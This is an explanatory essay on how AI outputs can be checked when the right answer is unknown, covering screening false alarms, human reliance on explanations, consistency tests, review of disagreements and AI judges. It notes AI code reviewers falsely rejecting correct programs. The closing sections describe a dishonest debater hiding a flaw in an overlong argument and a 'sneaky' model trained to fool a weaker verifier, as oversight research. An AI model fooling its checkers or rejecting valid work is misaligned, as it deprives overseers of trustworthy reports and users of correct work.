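In breast screening, most early flags would be false alarms. If 1% of women develop cancer six years after a mammogram, then among 10,000 women the Swedish systems would flag about 20 of the 100 future patients and 990 of the other 9,900. Only about 2% of the flagged women would be future patients. The number of women recalled also depends on the threshold. If Ambinder and colleagues' hospital had recalled every woman with an intermediate or elevated rating, it would have recalled 9,443 women, or 39% of those screened. That would have included 10 of the 18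 missed cancers, though in 7 of those 10 cases the system marked the wrong place.

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the Swedish researchers suggest reducing false alarms by requiring a change in score to last across two screenings. This would mean fewer needless tests but a delay of about two years for women who already have cancer.

Another way to check the AI's flags is to use a more sensitive test straight away. In a Swedish trial described by DenseBreast-info, researchers selected the 6.9% of women with the highest AI scores and invited a random group of them for an MRI. Of the 663 women invited, 559 attended. Hall reports 64 additional cancers per 1,000 MRI scans, or about 36 among the women who attended. These cancers were already present, so the researchers didn't have to wait years to learn whether the flags were right.

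Acting on flags also makes follow-up harder to interpret. If doctors treat flagged patients and prevent heart failure, the flags will look wrong. If they examine flagged women more closely, they will find more cancers, including some that would never have caused harm, and the flags will look better than they are. Researchers can avoid both problems by hiding the flags from doctors during follow-up, but only if it is ethical to withhold a warning that might be right.

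## Do people trust the right outputs, and do explanations help?

A doctor usually has to act on a machine's flag or ignore it long before events show whether it was right. To choose well, the doctor needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the machine more when it is more likely to be right. Many developers supply explanations to encourage this, but in most experiments explanations have made people agree with the machine more often without making them better at noticing its mistakes. The main exceptions are explanations that let people check the answer for themselves.

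### Measuring appropriate reliance

Suppose that a person answers a question alone, then sees a machine's answer and may change their mind. For experiments of this kind, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures:

$$\text{switching rate} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to correct advice}}{\text{times the person was wrong and the advice was correct}}$$

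$$\text{resistance rate} = \frac{\text{times the person resisted wrong advice}}{\text{times the person was right and the advice was wrong}}$$

They call these "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". Someone with perfectly calibrated trust would score 100% on both. The measures leave out questions on which the person and the machine agreed from the start, because these don't show whether the person relied on the machine.

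In this invented example, a person and a machine disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The machine is right on 60 of them and the person on 40. The columns show what happens with no explanation and with three kinds of explanation.

| | No explanation | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
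| Resists wrong advice | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Follows the machine | 42 | 50 | 62 | 50 |
| Final answers correct | 58 | 50 | 62 | 74 |

With kind A, the person follows the machine more often, but one rate gets worse and the other does not improve. A company that counted only how often users accepted advice could not tell kind A from the far better kind C.

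With Kind B, the person accepts more advice, both correct and wrong. They follow correct advice 20 percentage points more often than wrong advice, the same gap as without an explanation. Kind B is easier to mistake for a success because the final answers improve, but the person would have done almost as well by accepting all the advice.

Both measures depend on the reference answer. If that answer is wrong, a person who switches to a novel correct output counts as having followed wrong advice. Researchers avoid this problem by using questions with settled answers, so their experiments show how well people catch ordinary errors but provide little evidence about how people treat novel correct outputs.

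### Rejecting good advice and following bad advice

The best-known evidence that people trust machines too little is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In one experiment, participants used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. They chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a person. Participants also lost confidence in a model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

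Clinicians can also trust a model when it is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written case descriptions and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own and about 76% of the time with an ordinary AI model. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used models that were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw saliency maps, which could have warned them that a biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

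In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested 180 radiologists with an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. Access to its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. They gave the predictions, including correct ones, too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray and were likely to share some errors.

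Urging doctors to trust AI more would have helped these radiologists but harmed the clinicians in Jabbour's study. When a machine is much more accurate than an expert, it is right in most of their disagreements, but a doctor still needs a way to recognise when it is wrong.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published by mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lower performance when the AI alone was better.

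### When explanations mainly increase agreement

Schemmer and colleagues tested their two measures on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a program's advice. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the advice was wrong on half of them. For about half the participants, the program also highlighted the words that had influenced it. The switching rate was 38.9% with the highlights and 29.6% without, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The resistance rate hardly differed, at 69.5% with the highlights and 71.9% without. The highlights may have helped people accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice.

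Other kinds of explanation can make people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw similar past examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw which features had influenced the machine. But the people who saw examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who received no explanation.

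In an experiment close to kind B in the table, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people accept its advice more often, whether or not it was correct. This improved their decisions because most of the advice was right.

The system combined an assessment of the car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications, and some participants saw both. Seeing them made people more likely to accept the advice when the two assessments agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed. The researchers had made the system equally accurate in both situations, so agreement was not a reason to trust it more. Participants could not have known this, and outside the experiment, agreement between two sources often suggests that they are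 right. It is more worrying that participants did not become more cautious when the assessments conflicted.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Explanations based on examples or influential features generally had no effect on it, and neither did showing the machine's uncertainty. Second opinions had better results, as did "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept the advice, for example by delaying the explanation. However, in one well-known experiment, cognitive forcing reduced reliance on correct advice as well as wrong advice. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the findings may not apply to experts, such as a radiologist reading a scan.

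### What a model knows and what its users think it knows

A chatbot can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well users can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence, which chatbot users do not normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

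To compare the two, imagine drawing one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. The measure is

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{confidence in the correct answer} > \text{confidence in the wrong answer}),$$

which is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always tells them apart. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read their ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal numbers therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, and the explanations failed to convey most of it.

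Longer, more detailed explanations made people more confident in answers, whether or not the answers were right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, people scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is B".

Changing the wording helped people judge the model's answers. The researchers selected trials in which the model's language happened to match its confidence, expressing doubt when confidence was low. In these trials, people's estimates were closer to the truth and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. But their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most of them did not know enough to find a better one. When participants rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had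 been right 39% of the time. Knowing which answers to doubt is more useful to someone who can look up the question or ask a specialist.

These experiments used the old models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Participants who overestimated a model's accuracy may have done so partly because they expected an ordinary mix of questions. That expectation would not explain why they had such difficulty telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

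### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

A mathematician can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying 83 by 97, without knowing how a program found those factors. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they allow such a check. In their view, whether the explanation faithfully describes the machine's reasoning matters little. Highlighted words in a hotel review may show what influenced a program to label the review fake, but they do not let a reader confirm that it is.

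Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five cases where it did, people with the machine outperformed both people alone and the machine alone. In the 24 cases where it did not, this happened only three times, and each time it also happened without explanations. But Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and that decision can be a matter of opinion.

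Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea. Participants had to say which exit led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted. On a fifth of the mazes, the suggestion was wrong and the path went through a wall.

In the first of five experiments, with 340 people, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but it made them less likely to do so in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, while checking whether a line crosses a wall is quick. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", which are harder to follow, people accepted more wrong suggestions. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct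 answers earned more money.

These results suggest that people weigh up whether a check is worth the effort. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, $L$ the loss from an undetected mistake and $c$ the cost of checking. The check is worthwhile if

$$c < p\,d\,L.$$

Suppose the advice is wrong 10% of the time, a mistake wastes 100 minutes, and a full check takes 12 minutes and catches 90% of mistakes. The check saves an average of 9 minutes, less than the 12 it takes, so it is not worth doing. An explanation that cut the checking time to 3 minutes would make checking worthwhile only if the quicker check still caught enough mistakes. If it caught just 20%, it would save an average of 2 minutes and take 3.

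In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. Thirty percent of the facts were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by a language model.

Irons and colleagues reported how many answers people accepted and how many they judged correctly. The share of wrong answers they caught, $d$, follows from these. Both figures include the correct answers that people accepted, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers:

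$$\text{judged correctly} - \text{accepted} = 0.3d - 0.3(1-d).$$

For the whole article, the difference is 0.857 − 0.715 = 0.142, which gives $d \approx 0.74$. The last two rows of the table come from this calculation.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
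| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Correct answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The explanations saved the most time, but people who used them missed more than half of the errors. This barely shows in overall accuracy, because most of the answers were right and people were correct to accept them. If half of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged about 82% of them correctly with the article or the paragraphs and 69% with the explanations.

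So an explanation can be quick to read without making the answer quick to check. The paragraphs gave people evidence to compare with the answer, while the explanations gave them a second opinion to accept or reject. That opinion was also one-sided, because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer but had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given. An explanation that set out the case for and against the answer might have done less harm. On answers that summarised several parts of an article, people seemed to do better with the full text than with the paragraphs, although the difference could be due to chance.

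Inconsistencies can also give people something to check. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. The experiment appears to come from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025).

A good check doesn't help if people skip it or do it badly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, yet many still relied on its wrong answers. Some asked the chatbot itself to settle disagreements between sources. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) suggests a social reason why easy checks may not be enough. In its computer simulation, people copied others who used AI without checking. Making checks easier did not solve the problem, but letting people see when others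 had checked did. Nobody has tested this prediction on data from real workplaces.

### Should a machine have to give reasons?

If explanations so often fail to help people catch errors, it is less obvious that hospitals and regulators should insist on them. The philosopher Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that proven accuracy can be enough without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories have also supported treatments that later proved useless or harmful. Where theories are this unreliable, London thinks careful testing of whether something works matters more than a plausible explanation of why. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

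That restriction matters because the pneumonia network, which did well at two institutions and worse in Indiana, would have had an excellent record if nobody had tested it in Indiana. A drug trial measures whether patients recover, whereas a test of a diagnostic system often measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, describes a dispute about whether demanding transparency from machines is a double standard. John Zerilli and colleagues argue that proposed rules would hold machines to a higher standard than is normal or necessary for people. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh accept that the standards differ but think machines should meet the higher one.

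Ross compares opaque machines to experts rather than to ordinary people. Patients cannot follow most of a specialist's reasoning, but they can reasonably defer to the specialist because medical boards license doctors and can remove those licences, and because independently trained specialists usually reach the same conclusion. Ross suggests institutions could certify opaque systems in a similar way, partly by checking whether systems with different designs and training data agree.

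This would not permit every use of opaque AI. Ross's conditions include that no transparent method could do the task as well and that people cannot explain the system in the time available. The benefits must also outweigh the harm from failure. Ross expects these conditions to rule out many current uses.

One weakness of the comparison is that other specialists can question a specialist's reasoning, even when the patient can't follow it, and help decide whether the specialist keeps their licence. Nobody can examine a neural network's reasoning in the same way, so certifiers would have to rely mostly on results. Ross acknowledges that AI systems also lack the long history that has shown which ways of certifying experts work. Ross suggests counting epochs, or passes through the training data, as a substitute for years of experience. This is unconvincing because repeating the same examples does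 not test a system on new ones, and Nakkiran's network became easier to fool with further training.

Critics such as Rathkopf and Heinrichs also point out that a doctor's errors are more familiar than a network's strange errors. This is a good reason not to judge a machine by its error rate alone, but a weaker reason to demand explanations, since the clinicians who saw saliency maps from biased models were still misled. Testing a system widely and publishing the kinds of mistake it makes would probably do more than explanations to make its errors familiar. Engineers still need to know what causes the mistakes they have to repair, even if a doctor deciding whether to accept one output would benefit more from a way to check it than from an explanation.

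In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) put more emphasis on the user. They think people with good judgment, proper training and a basic knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly without understanding how it works. In one of their examples, an opaque system identifies an unarmed person as a threat. A security officer looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. If the same system controlled an autonomous weapon, there might be nobody able to stop it.

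The officer's judgment works here because the officer can see whether the person is holding a weapon. Even a radiologist with good judgment can't make that kind of check when a classifier responds to a texture no one can see.

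## How can an output be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

Programmers had a version of the radiologist's problem long before neural networks. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people often write a program because they do not know the answer. She called a program non-testable if nobody can say what its output should be, or if working that out would take too much effort.

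Weyuker suggested having a second team write the same program independently and comparing the outputs. This roughly doubles the cost, and both teams may make the same mistake. She also noted that testers can often tell an output is wrong without knowing the right one, because it is so implausible. That works for most errors, but it can also lead testers to reject a novel output that is correct.

### Testing how outputs are related

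Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a method that takes less work. A tester who cannot check one output may still know how two outputs should be related. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) gives the example of a search engine. Nobody knows how many results a search for "software" should return, but it should return more than a search for "software testing". Software engineers call checking such a relation metamorphic testing, and AI researchers usually call it a consistency check.

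One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two places. On a large map, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest, but if every road runs both ways, the distance from A to B should equal the distance from B to A. Because of a fault in one line, their program always keeps the newer distance when it finds another way to reach a place, instead of the shorter one. In effect, it travels to the nearest unvisited place, then to the nearest one from there, until it happens to reach its destination.

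Suppose there are three towns, A, B and C. The road from A to C is 4 km long, and the road from A to B is 10 km long. The correct distance from A to B is 10 km for both lengths of the third road in this table.

| Road from B to C | Program's answer from A to B | Program's answer from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| 12 km | 4 + 12 = 16 km | 10 km |
| 9 km | 4 + 9 = 13 km | 9 + 4 = 13 km |

With the 12 km road, the answers differ, so at least one is wrong. With the 9 km road, both answers are wrong but they match, so the program passes. Another check from Chen and colleagues catches the fault. The program's route from A to B goes through C, so the distances from A to C and from C to B should add up to 13 km. The program gives 4 km and 14 km, because its route from C to B goes to A first.

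Chen and colleagues recommend testing further even when an output is correct. In one example, a program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly finds 25 in sixth place, but searching for either neighbour, 18 or 40, shows that it skips part of the list.

Language is harder to test in this way because it is ambiguous. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes about 560,000 tests of three language models using 36 relations, one of which was that rewording an input should not change the answer. On average, the models' outputs violated the relations in 18% of tests. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate, at 14%.

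Terragni's group examined 937 of the apparent failures by hand and found that only about 62% were genuine. The rest were false alarms, such as when the rewording had changed the meaning or both answers were acceptable. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Even when a failure is genuine, engineers still have to find its cause among billions of weights.

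### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the method to questions that people cannot reliably answer. They wrote each rule in the form

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\big),$$

where $P$ is a relation between inputs that a person can confirm, and $Q$ is a relation that must then hold between the model's outputs. If $P$ holds and $Q$ does not, at least one output is wrong, although the check does not show which.

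They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers made changes that should leave this rating the same, or nearly the same, and measured how much it moved.

| Change | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.1 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board that has no pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
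| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | less than 0.01% |

Large failures were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance. A beginner could see that the two ratings conflict, even without knowing which is right.

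Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also searched for boards that would produce large failures, instead of choosing boards at random, and found up to nine times as many of the more serious failures. A low failure rate on random inputs may therefore make a system look more reliable than it is.

For forecasting, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events years in the future and counted strong violations of four rules:

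| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as world-record times, do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule, $P(A \mid B)P(B) = P(B \mid A)P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because the researchers took the square root of the gap between the two sides of Bayes' rule. A gap of 0.04 therefore counted as a strong violation, whereas the first two rules allowed gaps of up to 0.2. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations of the rewording rule.

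The bail experiment used the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects. It is hard to say who should get bail, partly because nobody can observe what a jailed suspect would have done if released, but a worse record should not improve a suspect's chances. The researchers made ten altered versions of each record, some better and some worse, and asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail. For 78 suspects (5%), it refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

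In a second legal test, a smaller model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact that had most influenced the model, half of its "no violation" predictions changed, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions.

### Consistent but wrong

These models are old, and newer ones pass some of the simpler checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on two such checks. One was whether a model gives a price at least as high a chance of passing $200,000 as of passing $220,000. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found frequent violations in a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1. Their system answered each question separately, which may have made it harder to keep the answers consistent.

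If consistency also indicated accuracy, forecasters could be compared before the events happen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given party wins. Anyone can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

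Forecasters that were more consistent in this sense also tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the rule. The best guide was the rule that

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B).$$

Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, respectively. The link is probably partly because stronger models are better at both following the rules and forecasting.

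A forecaster can be consistent without using any information about the questions. One that answers 0.5 to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording. It fails the rule above, which requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 where it would answer 0.5. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove particular inconsistencies, and found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on other checks.

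Yuan and colleagues had more success. They trained a small model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind each, and to revise them together. Inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, improved by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when the model had no access to the reasoning. A language model without this training removed every consistency violation but made the forecasts 4% worse.

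An error that a model makes consistently will pass any check of this kind. If a chess program had learned from the 1851 textbook that two bishops against a knight is a draw, it would probably call the position a draw however the board was rotated. Sampling several answers from a language model and choosing the most common has the same weakness. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an error that training has consistently built into a model appears in every sample.

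Consistency checks do not penalise an output for being unexpected. A novel correct output should pass them even if every expert disagrees with it, so these checks are a useful addition to tests that rely on experts.

### How to review disagreements

To find out which of two conflicting answers is right, somebody has to examine the case. Adjudication is a fresh review of cases where the machine and the reference answer disagree. A careful version works like this:

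1. Draw a random sample of the disagreements, so that nobody can pick the cases that favour one side.
2. Show reviewers both answers in random order, without revealing which came from the machine. Otherwise their general opinion of machines may influence them.
3. Have at least two reviewers decide independently before they discuss the case.
4. Let them answer "both wrong" or "undecidable". A reviewer who has to choose between two wrong answers will credit one of them.

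*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) used a similar review to test a program that sorts documents by the sensitive information they contain. Two reviewers relabelled 200 documents without seeing the original labels or the program's answers, and agreed on 197. The program had disagreed with the original labels on 25 documents. The reviewers concluded that the label was wrong in 15 of the 25 and the program was wrong in the other 10, so 60% of the recorded errors were false rejections.

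Crediting the program with those 15 answers raises its score from 175 to 190 out of 200, or 95%. (Dobrovolskyi gives 90.8%, after excluding five ambiguous documents, but that figure does not follow from these counts.) Even 95% may be too high, because the paper reports label errors only among documents where the program and the original label disagreed. If both were wrong in the same way, the document still counts as a success.

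### Why reviewing only disagreements inflates the score

Suppose that a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and that reviewers then settle every disagreement with the reference answers perfectly.

| | Questions | Counted as correct before the review | Counted as correct after the review | Machine really correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 880 | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| Only the machine right | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
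| Only the reference answer right | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 970 | 930 |

The machine's true accuracy is 93%. Its score was 92% before the review and 97% after it, so the review made the score less accurate. The reviewers corrected the 50 false rejections but never looked at the 40 false acceptances. Before the review, the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out.

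However good the reviewers are, a score corrected by reviewing only disagreements is too high by the share of answers on which the machine and the reference make the same error. That share can be large. On the benchmark of tobacco-company documents, the best model repeated many wrong labels but rarely disagreed with any label, so such a review would miss most of its errors.

Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution and have criticised it for decades. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, describe it as the traditional way to evaluate a new test against an accepted but imperfect one. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, generally advises against it because its estimates are biased. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has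 an appendix on its problems.

Some researchers now avoid rescoring a test after rechecking only the disagreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compared a new test for respiratory infections with an existing one and found 86 disagreements. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of them (64%). The researchers could have used this to raise the new test's score, but they left the results unchanged because they had used the third test only on disagreements and it could be wrong too.

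The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well. In the example above, the machine and the reference answers agree on 920 questions. Suppose that reviewers check 200 of these and find that both are wrong on 9, or 4.5%. The machine's estimated accuracy is then

$$\frac{N_d\,a_d + N_a\,a_a}{N} = \frac{80 \times 0.625 + 920 \times 0.955}{1{,}000} \approx 92.9\%,$$

where $N_d$ and $N_a$ are the numbers of disagreements and agreements, and $a_d$ and $a_a$ are the shares in which reviewers found the machine correct. With a sample of 200, this estimate could be off by about 2.5 percentage points either way. Agreements take more work per error found, since most of them are correct, but no number of extra disagreements would reveal the shared errors. Reviewers should also see the two kinds of case mixed together, so that they do not assume somebody must be wrong. Even then, they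 will not correct a mistaken belief that they share with the reference answer.

### Can AI models do the reviewing?

Human review is slow, so developers often ask language models to judge outputs. Liu and colleagues list several known biases of AI judges, such as favouring longer answers or their own. A stricter judge may also reject more correct work, a problem Farrag investigated in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026).

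An earlier study by Jin and Chen had found that models rejected far more correct programs when asked to explain any fault and fix it than when asked only for a verdict. Farrag repeated the study with six newer models. The rate of false rejection depended heavily on the answer key:

| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's results | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
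| Farrag's models, after a check of the labels with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after adjudication of disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Some of the original labels were wrong because the released test files for one of the three collections of programs defined the tests but never ran them. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 that were meant to be faulty.

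Even the stronger tests missed many faults. Farrag examined all 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix, and confirmed faults in 39 programs beyond those already known to be faulty. Many of these faults occurred in unusual cases, such as very large numbers. In 29 of the 39 programs, a model that rejected the program had identified the real fault. The answer key had recorded these correct rejections as errors, and the models' explanations helped to show that they were correct.

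This adjudication concentrated on rejected programs, so it has the bias described above. A faulty program that all six models accepted still counts as a correct acceptance. Farrag acknowledges the problem and uses the labels from before adjudication for the main result. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejection by about 5 percentage points on those labels and about 2 points on the adjudicated ones.

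A developer may accept this drawback because a rejection with a fix is much more useful than a verdict alone. The models rarely accepted faulty programs with either prompt (about 1% of the time). In one case, a model reviewing a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers showed that the function would repeat the same step forever for 35 and 21, and then corrected the function. The developer could run that example to check the claim. Of the fixes that models proposed for faulty programs, 93.1% passed the tests.

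Farrag estimates that among 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, the longer prompt would produce about two more false rejections and about nine working fixes. But 28.9% of the edits to correct programs produced code that failed the tests or did not run, not counting programs later found to be faulty.

A consistency check can help separate correct rejections from false ones. Jin and Chen proposed running the original program and the model's fix on the same inputs. If the two always behave alike, the supposed fault probably does not exist, and the rejection can be reversed. In Farrag's study, this and a related test reduced the false rejection rate for Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%.

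In 82 rejections of supposedly correct programs, the fix gave a different output from the original program on some input. In 64 of these, the written requirement allowed that input. The requirement supported the fix in 57 cases and the original program in only 2.

### Debate between models

When a fault in an output is hard to find, two models can debate in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each model defends a different answer and points out flaws in the other's argument. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute and that the judge has to check only the point that decides the dispute.

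Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges had not read the story, but could see which of the models' quotations from it were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges chose it 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

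The benefit is less clear when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate was more reliable than hearing from one model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. On the other tasks, the comparison with the judge answering alone gave mixed results.

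A dishonest debater may also be able to make an argument so long that its opponent cannot find the mistake it knows is there. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, addresses this with different rules. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the exact mistake. The paper proves that an honest strategy can win under these rules, but only if small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. This mathematical result gives little evidence of how well present models would follow the rules.

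Debate also depends on at least one side presenting the truth. Khan and colleagues knew the right answer, so they could ensure this by assigning it to one debater. If two copies of a model share a false belief and choose their own positions, the belief may go unchallenged. Liu and colleagues object similarly to AI review in general, because it provides no outside standard of truth.

### Training models to be checkable

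Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model in two roles. It earned rewards in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The researchers repeated the process over several rounds, so the verifier kept learning to catch new kinds of misleading solutions.

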